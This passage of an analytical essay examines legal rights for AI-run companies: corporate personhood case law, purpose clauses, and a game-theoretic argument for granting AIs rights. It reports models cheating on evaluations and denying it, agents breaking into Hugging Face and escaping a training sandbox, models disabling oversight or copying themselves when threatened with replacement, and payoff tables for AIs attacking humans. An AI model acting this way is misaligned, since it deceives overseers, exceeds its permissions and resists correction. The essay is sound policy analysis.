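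It is less certain whether cheating on a small task predicts anything worse. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) states the worry in its title. Anthropic research from August 2026 provides some evidence for it. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the research found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. The same article describes an incident in July in which a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test and committed what would be a serious crime for a human. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers that would help them pass.

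Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Delaware draft makes each agent keep a signed record of its actions, but the models' failure to admit cheating is a good reason to have other software make the record.

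Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

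This could happen in Luna's shop because it has a lead agent and specialised assistants. Regulators usually publicise a penalty to discourage others, but if agents at other companies read about the offence, some might copy it. A regulator may therefore have to publish the penalty without describing how the offence was committed.

### A model that got online

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had got round the company's restrictions and gained limited internet access, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained in November. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months, and that the company was also reviewing cases where agents searching US government websites had done more than they were asked to.

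*OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI has since cut off internet access for frontier models in training. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

An AI-run company could not use the main remedy, because it has to be online to trade. The 35-second stop would be more useful, but an agent can sign a contract in less time, and stopping the agent would not cancel the contract. The 35 seconds also begin only after someone has noticed the problem and ordered the stop. OpenAI owned the model and controlled the computers, so it needed nobody's permission to stop the model. Whether a regulator would have the legal authority to stop an AI person is a separate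 question.

### Four reasons for the same purchase

Suppose a freight company needs 40 containers and its agent buys 400. The right legal response depends on why the agent bought so many, which the accounts would not show.

The agent may have made an error, such as adding a zero. Luna's candles are probably an example. The company should bear the loss, as it would for a human clerk's mistake, but dissolving it would be pointless. A spending cap would limit the damage.

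Perhaps the owner had written "get ready for a busy year", and the agent misread this as an order to expand. Agency law handles such cases fairly well, because an agent's actual authority depends partly on how it could reasonably understand its instructions. The owner chose the words and is in the best position to change them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* suggests that doing too much is a common complaint. Of 3,607 incidents that users reported, a classifier labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Users report problems that they notice and that annoy them, so these figures leave out cheating that nobody noticed.

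If the owner had promised the agent's developer a bonus for each container the company owned, the agent might have bought 400 rusty ones at scrap prices. That would be a shortcut to the assigned goal, like the unpaid refunds in Vending-Bench. A purpose clause would do little to prevent it, because buying containers is part of the freight business. The law has to forbid the conduct itself, through rules on fraud, price-fixing or breaking into computers, and whoever designed the bonus should share the blame.

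Finally, the agent might want the containers to house servers on which it could run more copies of itself. It would then be pursuing a different goal, which neither clearer instructions nor a fine on the company would change. Someone would have to stop the agent and check every other company that uses the same model. None of the shops has produced a case this dramatic, but a different goal can also be mild. Claudius, which came from a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, gave discounts to people who asked nicely even though its job was to make a profit. The law would ideally lead a shop's owner to replace such an agent, but there would be little urgency.

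A regulator would often have to guess which of the four had happened. Complete logs would help, as would rerunning the agent with slightly different instructions to see whether it still bought 400.

### Law-following AI

One proposal is to train agents to obey the law without giving them any rights. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes settings, particularly government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would carry out crimes that a human employee might refuse to commit. The agent would have legal duties of its own but could not own property or sue anyone.

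A legal duty placed on an AI agent would mainly serve as a standard for humans to build and test against, since the software itself has nothing to lose. The state could bar an agent from certain work until its developer had shown that it obeyed the relevant laws, much as an aircraft has to pass tests before it carries passengers. On the Orthodox View, anything that holds duties is already a legal person, so O'Keefe and colleagues' agent might count as a very limited one after all. Such an agent fits more easily into the bundle theory.

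O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate laws into code rule by rule, as earlier writers imagined, because language models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. Deliberative alignment, a training method OpenAI introduced in 2024, shows how an agent might be taught to follow the law. A model learns to recall the relevant part of a written policy and reason about it before answering, and a second model grades the result against the policy. A developer could replace the policy with statutes and court decisions. Testers could then put the agent in situations where it would gain by breaking the law, such as a simulated market where a rival offers to fix prices, and see what it does.

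O'Keefe and colleagues would start by requiring AI agents to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and leave the full list of laws for later work. Requiring agents to obey every law would be a mistake, since statute books contain many trivial or forgotten offences that nobody enforces against humans. An agent trading between Rotterdam and Wilmington would also need to know which jurisdiction's law took priority when the two conflicted.

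An agent trained to follow the law should refuse to fix prices, and it might have caught the problem with the onions. It would reliably keep to its company's purpose only if a legislature required it to by law. Delaware's draft comes close by requiring the agent to comply with the operating agreement, and the agent would treat that duty as binding even without a penalty.

### Whether an agent can follow a vague purpose

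One objection is that nobody can specify a business purpose well enough for a machine to follow. Training needs examples of right and wrong answers, and people may not agree on the right answer in cases as hard as the Hammersmith swaps.

Vague rules can still be useful despite this objection. Human managers often follow vague instructions, mostly by sticking to the clear cases and asking about the others. An agent could likewise estimate whether a court would allow an action, go ahead if it clearly would, and ask if unsure. Somebody still has to decide how sure the agent must be. Suppose a freight agent thinks a court would be 70% likely to accept a fuel contract as a hedge. If it goes ahead at 70%, it will often exceed its purpose, but if it needs 99%, it will keep interrupting its owner. The owner also has a reason to approve anything profitable, so doubtful cases would have to go to someone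 independent.

One model may run thousands of companies, each with its own purpose, so its developer can train only a general habit of respecting whatever purpose the instructions give. That habit may not extend to unforeseen cases, but researchers can measure whether it does. Efroni's tests, for example, vary how much warning agents get about a possible cheat, to see whether the warnings also prevent exploits they don't cover.

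A regulator could run a similar test before registering a company. It could show the agent 200 proposed deals, some plainly within the company's purpose and some doubtful, and compare the agent's answers with those of a panel of lawyers. The company would need a different agent if the lawyers agreed with each other but the agent answered differently. If the lawyers disagreed with each other, the founder would need to rewrite the purpose clause.

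The test should include deals that the clause permits but the legislature would oppose. An agent that followed only the wording would lease every cold store in the port. An agent that had learned to follow the intention behind its instructions might stop and ask first, which no purpose clause could make it do. But an owner who would profit from the leases would have little reason to choose the second agent unless the law required it.

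## How a limited set of rights can grow

An agent can obey its purpose clause and still gain much more power than the legislature intended. It can use a few basic rights to hire staff and buy computers and political influence, without any change in the law. An AI-run company might do this in a few years. Courts can also decide that whoever holds those basic rights must have others too, a process that took more than a century for US companies.

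### Growth by use

Suppose a legislature lets an AI-run company own property, make contracts and sue so that it can arrange sea freight. These rights would let the company do more than arrange freight. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), a statute restating what companies in that state can do, lists powers to buy shares, borrow, lend, manage partnerships and appoint agents. Nearly all of these are ways of making contracts or owning property.

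The freight company starts by renting servers to quote prices and track ships, and it rents more as it makes money. The agent can also use spare capacity on these servers to study currency markets or run more copies of itself. Some agents need income to keep running. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, mentions agents whose task is to fund their own token budgets.

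An AI that acts through a company can hire people who have all the rights that the statute withheld from it. The AI may be unable to appear in court, hold a customs broker's licence or sit on a board of directors, but it can pay people who do. A ban on political donations by the company, for example, would not stop a well-paid consultant from donating to a candidate whom the client would obviously like.

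Next, the company puts $200,000 of spare cash into a new LLC that trades currencies. The freight company has only made an investment, and the LLC has no freight clause to breach because its founding document allows any lawful business. For much of the nineteenth century this step would have been illegal because American corporations could not own shares in other corporations, as the law professor Sarah Haan explains in Bloomberg Government's *Delaware Entity Voting Should Sound Alarm Over Corporate Power* (2026). Delaware gave them that right at the end of the century, which made holding companies possible. The LLC might not even need a human manager, if Nay is right that existing state law does not clearly require one. According to Yampolskiy's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* (2018), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued much the same.

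Finally, the company pays a lobbyist to ask the legislature to change "sea freight" in the statute to "logistics and related finance". This step can remove the limit itself, even though lobbying is legal and common and a freight company has an obvious interest in freight law. It may not take much spending. *The New Political Kingmakers*, by Move to Amend, a group that campaigns against corporate political power, points out that lawmakers only have to believe that stricter regulation would bring millions of dollars in opposition spending. One small freight company could not make such a threat, but a trade association of a thousand AI-run companies could. If the legislature banned the spending, the company could ask a court to strike down the ban.

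A legislature could break this chain at any point, but each restriction would also get in the way of ordinary business.

| Step | Restriction that would stop it | Cost to an ordinary freight business |
|---|---|---|
| Renting more computing power | A cap on servers, which only the regulator can raise | It turns customers away in a busy season while it waits for permission |
| Hiring people to do what the AI may not | A rule that treats their acts for the company as the company's own | It must check the work of every lawyer, broker and inspector it uses |
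| Forming or funding other companies | A ban on owning shares and on lending outside the business | It cannot join with others to own a terminal, or accept shares from a bankrupt customer who owes it money |
| Lobbying | A ban on political spending | It cannot pay anyone to tell legislators that a proposed port rule is unworkable |
| Suing to remove a restriction | A rule that only the owner can sue, as in Delaware's draft | It waits for the owner before it can chase an unpaid bill |

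The ban on owning shares probably achieves the most relative to its drawbacks. The freight market is finite, so a company that can spend money only on freight will eventually run out of worthwhile things to buy. A company that can also buy shares in other companies doesn't face that limit. The legislature could make exceptions for bank deposits and government bonds, so that the company could keep its cash somewhere safe.

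Even so, a contract can imitate ownership. The freight company could agree to pay all of a currency trader's costs in return for 95% of the profits. To prevent this, the legislature would also have to restrict profit-sharing contracts, but shipowners use those legitimately to pool their vessels and divide the earnings.

### The "rights monster"

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that almost any grant of rights to AI, including the creation of machine-only corporations, is a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

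*Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) gives the main steps of the argument that an AI's limited rights could grow. Rights exist to free their holder from control, so giving them to an AI means losing some control over it. Companies have gained many human rights over several hundred years, and an AI that ran a company would get those rights all at once. It could, for example, give money to super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited sums on US elections. People also find it much easier to see an AI as a person than to see a company as one, and an AI can argue for its own rights. If it gained the right to vote, it could outvote humans by copying itself.

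Legally, the company holds its rights and the AI can no longer use them once the owner replaces it, so the AI does not quite inherit them. But if the owner never looks at what the AI is doing, the difference between holding the rights and using them has little practical effect.

Neither Delaware's draft nor Argentina's bill is about voting, but companies that own property in Fenwick Island, a small town in Delaware, can already vote in its elections. The state's General Assembly amended the town's charter to allow this in 2008. The American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware challenged the practice, and Judge Craig Karsnitz upheld it in May 2026. He called the idea of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town "frightening and the stuff of science fiction", according to a news report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Delaware Judge Rules 2 Million Non-Human Corporate Identities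 Can Vote*. An AI-run company that bought a plot in Fenwick Island might well qualify to vote. Haan notes that one person could create several entities to hold several plots and so control several votes. An AI could presumably do the same, but it would have to buy the land, so it couldn't multiply its votes as easily as it could copy software.

Other critics of AI rights expect a few humans to end up with the power instead. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, holds that the best analogy to robot rights is corporate rights, whose most important effect has been to undermine the rights of workers, consumers and voters. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) likewise argues that the rich have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape accountability. On this view, the freight company's growing wealth is a problem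 because of who owns the company. Hoel and Aguirre's outcome also requires the owners to become unable or unwilling to stop their agents. Unwillingness is easier to imagine, since an owner who is getting rich has little reason to interfere.

### Whether the usual checks on companies would work

Ordinary companies already have every right in the freight example, and they have not disempowered humanity. Competition limits their profits, governments tax them, and regulators can fine them or close them down. Granting a right also doesn't always remove control, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that the law could require an off-switch even in AI systems that it recognised as natural persons. But the usual checks on companies rely on things that an AI-run company may lack.

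Competition works when rivals make their own decisions. If a thousand freight companies use the same model, they may all arrive at the same high price without communicating, and the main US law against price-fixing requires an agreement. The agents in Vending-Bench had to contact their rivals to fix prices, which left evidence. Competition also rewards low costs, so a company with no wages to pay would tend to take business from those that employ people.

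A company with human staff pays out much of its income in wages, and its owners usually want dividends. An AI-run company with a patient owner could keep nearly all of its income. Suppose two companies each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year after tax. After 20 years, one that keeps all its profits will have about $38 million, while one that pays out three-quarters of them will have about $2.7 million. If a corporation keeps more profit than its business reasonably needs so that its shareholders can avoid tax, US law imposes an extra 20% tax on the excess. But an AI agent could argue, perhaps truthfully, that its business needed the profits to buy more servers.

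Regulators depend heavily on insiders who refuse illegal orders, report them to the authorities, or testify against their bosses to avoid prison. A company with no human staff has no such insiders. Complete logs would make up for some of the loss if the agent could not edit them and somebody read them.

Speed and copying would be easier to deal with, at least for companies. An agent can copy itself in minutes, but it cannot form a company without a state registering it. A limit such as one new company a month per owner would hardly affect ordinary businesses and would give officials time to notice a pattern. The limit would have to include companies that the owner held through other companies.

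The lack of human staff therefore seems a bigger problem than speed. Hoel and Aguirre's warning is most convincing for companies whose owners neither supervise them nor pay for the harm they do. It is weaker where an owner has money at stake and can dissolve the company at any time, as under Delaware's draft. Their claim that almost any grant of rights leads to disaster holds only if every owner, regulator and legislature fails to act in time, and they would have to show why that would happen.

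### How US companies gained constitutional rights

An essay from Verso Books calls it perverse that US companies gained rights through constitutional amendments intended to protect formerly enslaved people. The crucial case was Santa Clara County v Southern Pacific Railroad (1886). California let individuals, but not railroads, deduct a mortgage from the taxable value of their property. The railroad argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws.

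The Supreme Court decided the case on the narrower question of which officials could assess the value of the railroad's fences. But the Court's reporter, who published its decisions, added a note. According to the note, Chief Justice Waite had announced before the argument that all the judges thought the amendment applied to these corporations. The note gave no reasons, but Justice Field had already argued in a lower court that the amendment protects a company because it protects the people who make it up. Within three years the Supreme Court was treating the question as settled.

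In First National Bank of Boston v Bellotti (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that closely resembled a purpose clause. The law let a company spend money on a referendum only if the question materially affected its business, and the legislature had declared that a question about personal income tax never did. Justice White wrote in dissent that the "State need not permit its own creation to consume it", but Justice Powell reasoned for the majority that the value of speech to the public does not depend on whether the speaker is a company.

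In Citizens United v Federal Election Commission (2010), also decided by five votes to four, the Court held that companies could spend their own money to support or oppose candidates, provided they acted independently of the candidates' campaigns. The majority described companies as associations of citizens and said that citizens do not lose their right to speak by joining together. Companies were still banned from giving money directly to federal candidates.

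In Burwell v Hobby Lobby (2014), the Court extended religious rights to some companies under a federal statute rather than the Constitution. The family that owned the Hobby Lobby craft shops objected to paying for certain contraceptives through the company's health insurance. The statute protected a "person's" exercise of religion, and federal law normally counts companies as persons. By another vote of five to four, the Court held that a closely held company could claim this protection, because protecting the company's religious exercise protected the humans who owned and controlled it.

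### What the courts refused

The Supreme Court has also refused to extend some rights to companies. In Hale v Henkel (1906), it held that a company cannot use the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination to withhold its documents. The Court reasoned that because the state creates a company and gives it its powers, the state may investigate whether the company has exceeded them. In the same case, it gave companies some protection against unreasonable searches. The Court considered what each right was for, without deciding whether a company was a person for every purpose.

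The US Supreme Court did much the same in Federal Communications Commission v AT&T (2011). AT&T had given the FCC records during an investigation, and a trade group that included its competitors requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts some records whose release would invade "personal privacy". AT&T argued that if a company is a "person", it must have "personal" privacy too. The Court unanimously disagreed, because "personal" ordinarily refers to individuals, not companies.

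These cases look more like a series of separate choices than a slide from one right to the next. The refusal of 1906 still stands, and companies can fund election campaigns but have no constitutional right to vote. Companies have also sometimes lost protection. Early in the twentieth century the Court often struck down economic regulation to protect freedom of contract, but it largely stopped doing so in 1937. In 1990 it allowed Michigan to ban companies from spending on candidates' elections, a decision that Citizens United later overruled. *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?* (Boyle, 2024) describes companies as having some, but not all, of the personhood rights of human beings.

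That is only partly reassuring for a legislature that wants to keep its grant of rights narrow. Judges made the choices, several of them by a single vote. Political spending is also the right that a company can most easily use to change the limits on its other rights.

### Trying to take political spending back

Hawaii is one of two US states now testing whether a legislature can withhold one power from companies and keep it withheld. Its governor signed a bill in May 2026 under which companies there will have no power, from July 2027, to spend money on candidates, parties or ballot questions. The Act declares that such spending is never "necessary or convenient" to a company's business, which closes the loophole that Hammersmith council tried to use for its swaps. It also makes the spending "ultra vires and void" and removes the usual protection for contracts that exceed a company's powers,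 so a television station that sold a company an election advert might be unable to collect payment. But the ban does not seem to cover lobbying, so a company could still pay someone to persuade legislators to change a bill.

Montana's voters approved a similar ban on 3 November 2026 with 65% of the vote, according to Winger (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending*. The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) reports that some non-profit corporations and the state's Republican Party challenged it in federal court the same day, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The corporations were using their right to sue to keep their right to spend. The state's attorney general will not defend the ban, and its sponsors have asked to do so instead, according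 to O'Brien (2026), in *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban on corporate*.

Both measures rely on the difference between forbidding an act and never granting the power to do it. In *The Corporate Power Reset That Makes Citizens United Irrelevant*, Moore (2025) argues that states can end corporate political spending despite the Supreme Court's decision because they decide what powers companies have. Hawaii's Act adopts this reasoning. It interprets the Court as having recognised constitutional rights to use powers that states had granted, so those rights would not protect acts that a company has no power to do. Critics expect the Supreme Court to reject the idea, according to *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative to strip* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

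Bellotti gives the critics a strong case, because the Court in 1978 rejected Justice White's argument that a state may limit the companies it creates. The Court may also see little difference between forbidding a company to speak and not granting it the power to speak. If Hawaii and Montana lose, a legislature might be unable to keep an AI-run company out of elections, however it words the grant of powers. It could still try to make some benefit conditional on the company not campaigning. Charities already give up campaigning in return for favourable tax treatment, and Hawaii's legislators argue that the same principle applies to limited liability.

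Hawaii's Act has another weakness. It also covers companies from other states that spend money on Hawaii's elections, and if a final court ruling blocks any part of that provision, the whole Act becomes invalid. The drafters presumably did not want to stop local companies from spending while companies from Delaware continued. The law firm Holtzman Vogel's *Hawaii Governor Signs First-of-Its-Kind Legislation to Circumvent Citizens United; Legal Challenges Expected* similarly warns that businesses in Hawaii would be at a disadvantage. A state that restricted its own AI-run companies would face the same difficulty with AI-run companies from elsewhere.

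### Two analogies that could extend rights to AI

Courts often extend the law by analogy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) identifies two groups of US cases, one about companies and one about animals, that lawyers could use to claim rights for AI. Ehrett opposes AI personhood but thinks some form of it is likely.

The simpler route is to treat whatever an AI writes as the speech of the company that controls it. The AI then benefits from rights the company already has, and no court needs to recognise the AI as a person. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, made a version of this argument after a fourteen-year-old user killed himself and his mother sued. Its lawyers wrote that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.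 Ehrett cautions that this falls well short of a ruling that the output is not speech, and thinks the case law is generally moving in the companies' favour.

Companies sometimes want to avoid responsibility for what their systems write. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, recalls Air Canada's argument to a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own conduct. The tribunal rejected the argument, but Air Canada would have had a much stronger case if a statute had made the chatbot a legal person.

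The animal cases could support rights for the AI itself. In the 2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal welfare organisation, asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. It argued that they were legal persons because they were self-aware, pursued goals, communicated and had a sense of morality. An appeal court refused, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally responsible for their actions. Ehrett points out that language models appear to have many of the same traits, and that a campaign for AI rights would be far better funded.

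A grant of limited personhood could strengthen the animal analogy, though Ehrett does not make this point. If a statute made an AI liable for its debts, the AI's lawyers could argue that it already had duties, which the chimpanzees lacked. Ehrett would reply that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot or the model behind it would be responsible. That reply is reasonable, but a court would find it harder to accept once the legislature had declared that AI systems could be liable. A legislature worried about this could give both the duties and the rights to the company and leave the AI as property.

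### Rights without human members

The Supreme Court has often justified a company's rights by pointing to the humans behind it. In Citizens United they were citizens who had joined together, and in Hobby Lobby they were a family with religious beliefs. This reasoning would not help an AI that was a legal person in its own right and had no owner, because it would have no members whose rights a court could protect.

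Bellotti instead rests on the value of speech to the people who hear it. Voters might learn something from an AI's argument about port taxes even if no human had written it. Character.AI similarly argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. An AI with no human members could therefore have a plausible claim to free speech but not to religious freedom.

Schneier thinks free speech law presumes a speaker who can be persuaded, shamed or jailed. It also presumes that speech takes effort and that people have time to hear the replies, but a machine can produce millions of personalized political messages in an hour. These are good reasons for a court not to extend Bellotti, but the decision does not require a court to accept them.

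In Hale v Henkel (1906), the US Supreme Court refused to give corporations the privilege against self-incrimination. That refusal would transfer to AI more easily than most of the rights corporations have gained. If a state creates an AI person and limits its powers, it has the same reason to inspect the AI's records as it had to inspect the tobacco company's records in that case. An AI person therefore probably could not use the privilege to withhold its logs from a regulator.

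An AI-run company of the kind Delaware proposes would have a stronger claim to constitutional rights than an AI with no owner, because the company could invoke its owner's rights. If a family business owned it, the family could argue that a ban on the company's political spending silenced them. A legislature that requires a human owner to keep control of the company would therefore also strengthen the company's claim to rights. However, Hobby Lobby concerned people who both owned and controlled their company, and an owner who left every decision to an AI agent would fit that description less well.

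## Whether wider rights would give an AI reason to obey the law

Since a few basic rights can lead to much more power, a cautious legislature might grant an AI as few as possible. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this could be dangerous. An AI that can't own anything, and whose owner can switch it off at will, has little to lose by fighting humans. If it could make contracts, hold property and sue, it would have future income to protect, and so a reason to avoid conflict. Their argument uses game theory, the study of how each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

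### The game without rights

Salib and Goldstein write about AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals and which can predict how people will react. These systems would also be "moderately powerful", meaning they would have some chance of beating humans in a conflict but could not win without heavy losses. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak to qualify.

Current law treats an AI as its owner's property. If an AI shared 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would want to replace it with one that shared 80%, and the authorities would help the owner if the AI resisted. The AI could not achieve its goals once deleted, so it would have a reason to attack first.

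The model has two players, humans and AIs, each of which can attack or ignore the other. Humans could attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

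If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

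The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. They are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes what the other side had, that fighting destroys some of it, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be a different game, such as an "assurance game", in which each side prefers peace as long as the other does too. In that case, peace would be possible without new rights.

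### Why penalties and a ban on deletion may fail

The law could instead impose duties on AIs and punish any breach, but the threat of a fine gives an AI no further reason to obey if it already expects to be deleted.

A right not to be deleted would help only in some cases, because the owner could still make the AI work entirely for the owner's benefit. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this right moves 1,500 from humans to an obedient AI, which leaves humans with 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. Whatever the AI gained would also come at humans' expense, so it would have good reason to doubt that they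 would respect the right for long.

### How trade changes the game

Trade can benefit both sides. If goods are worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, a sale at a price of 3 leaves each with 3. Without courts, the buyer would do best to take the goods and keep the money, so the seller would not deliver. An enforceable contract solves this. An AI might, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it.

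Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract never to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce ordinary contracts because they are small, and the two sides can keep making them. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a one-sided attack would bring the attacker.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
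|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The AI's best choice is now to trade if humans trade. If it expects humans to attack, its best choice is still to attack, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Mutual trade and mutual attack are both equilibria, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

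The AI's choice depends on how much it trusts humans. If trade is worth 5,001 to the AI, cooperating makes sense only if it is about 99.9% sure that humans will not attack. That threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17% at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous, so they think cooperation is the more rational choice. They would also grant the rights early, before AIs became dangerous. If humans shared profits with systems that they could easily exploit, later AIs would have good evidence that humans meant to cooperate.

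Some evidence from human history links trade with peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and about twice as many studies link trade with peace as with conflict. However, neither side in those cases could copy its own workers at will.

### What the AI has to want

The argument works only if an AI has goals of its own that money or computing power would help it achieve. Salib and Goldstein point to tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to another server. *How to Count AIs* adds an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. But a model could respond to a penalty in a simulation without having a lasting goal to save up for.

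The AI must also care about distant gains. If it values each trade 1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 each adds up to only 300. For the series to be worth 5,000, the discount can be no more than 0.06% per trade. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is too optimistic, because at a higher discount no number of trades would add up to 5,000.

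Another problem is that an attacker in the model ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI would probably keep much of its earlier income, so it would compare 5,000 with the value of future trade. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides knew when trade would stop, attacking could become attractive well before that date.

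### Companies as a way to bargain with AI

Salib and Goldstein wrote *How to Count AIs* with Yonathan Arbel, another law professor. The paper applies some of the same reasoning to a more familiar legal form, a company, which humans would own and AIs would run. It calls this an A-corp. To avoid losing the company's money and computing power, its AI managers would give broad authority only to AIs that shared their goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to run out of money, so most of the survivors would have fairly consistent goals and would respond to fines.

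*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) connects the A-corp to the bill that Argentina's government sent to its Congress on 29 May. Arbel and his colleagues write that President Milei has the right instinct and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection to the plan can be answered.

But the A-corp would give an AI less than *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes. Salib and Goldstein object to current law partly because an owner can take whatever an AI earns. The owner of an A-corp might do much the same by paying out its profits or putting another model in charge. The AI would have a reason to protect the company's assets while it controlled them, but no assurance that it would stay in control.

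### Why a narrow grant may weaken the incentive

In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers. If that AI ran a freight company and could spend its income only on freight, each trade would benefit the company but wouldn't help the AI find primes. The spending limit would keep the money in the freight business, but it would also remove the AI's reason to trade rather than attack. An AI that wanted only to do its freight job well would value even this narrow right, but it would also have the least need for an incentive.

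A legislature could compromise by letting the AI earn money only from freight but spend a tenth of the profit on computing time for its own use. The AI would then have something to lose by breaking the law. However, it might use the computing time to become more powerful, so somebody would have to monitor that use too.

Rights that the state can easily revoke raise a similar problem. The threat of losing its rights for a breach gives an AI a reason to obey, because obeying prevents the loss, but if the state can revoke the rights at will, the AI may lose them however well it behaves. If the AI makes one trade worth 3 each day, a 20% chance each year of losing its rights regardless of conduct would cut the value of its future trade to about 5,000. At any higher risk, the AI would gain more by attacking humans who were still willing to trade than by trading with them.

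A trial with a fixed end could give an AI even less reason to obey the law. Delaware's 24-month limit makes the experiment safer for the state, but it also gives the AI less to lose. The limit would allow about 730 daily trades, worth 2,190 in all. These figures only illustrate the model, and a participant might hope that permanent legislation would follow.

Salib and Goldstein warn against penalties so harsh that AIs could no longer trade productively, and note that extreme taxes would make AIs' rights worthless. But they would probably deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, reproduce and keep their activities private, because these could let an AI gain power quickly or hide it. They take no firm position on political rights, since foreign companies and immigrants have fairly secure contracts and property without being able to vote. Their argument is therefore compatible with many limits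 on an AI's power, but much less compatible with a rule that it may use its earnings for only one purpose.

Alexander and colleagues suggest that a stable legal status might encourage advanced AIs to cooperate. Alexander and Simon think that rights like a company's may not give an AI enough reason to obey the law when its survival is at stake, and that it might then need rights the state cannot take away.

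### An AI that no longer needs to trade

An extremely powerful AI could take what it wanted. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain such an AI, but they think it would have to be very powerful, because even the winner of a war loses whatever the war destroys. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting would give each side 40% of the original resources on average, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more.

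The same arithmetic is less reassuring if the AI is stronger. With a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from a war and humans 4%. Peace would still be possible, but the AI would accept it only if it got at least 76%.

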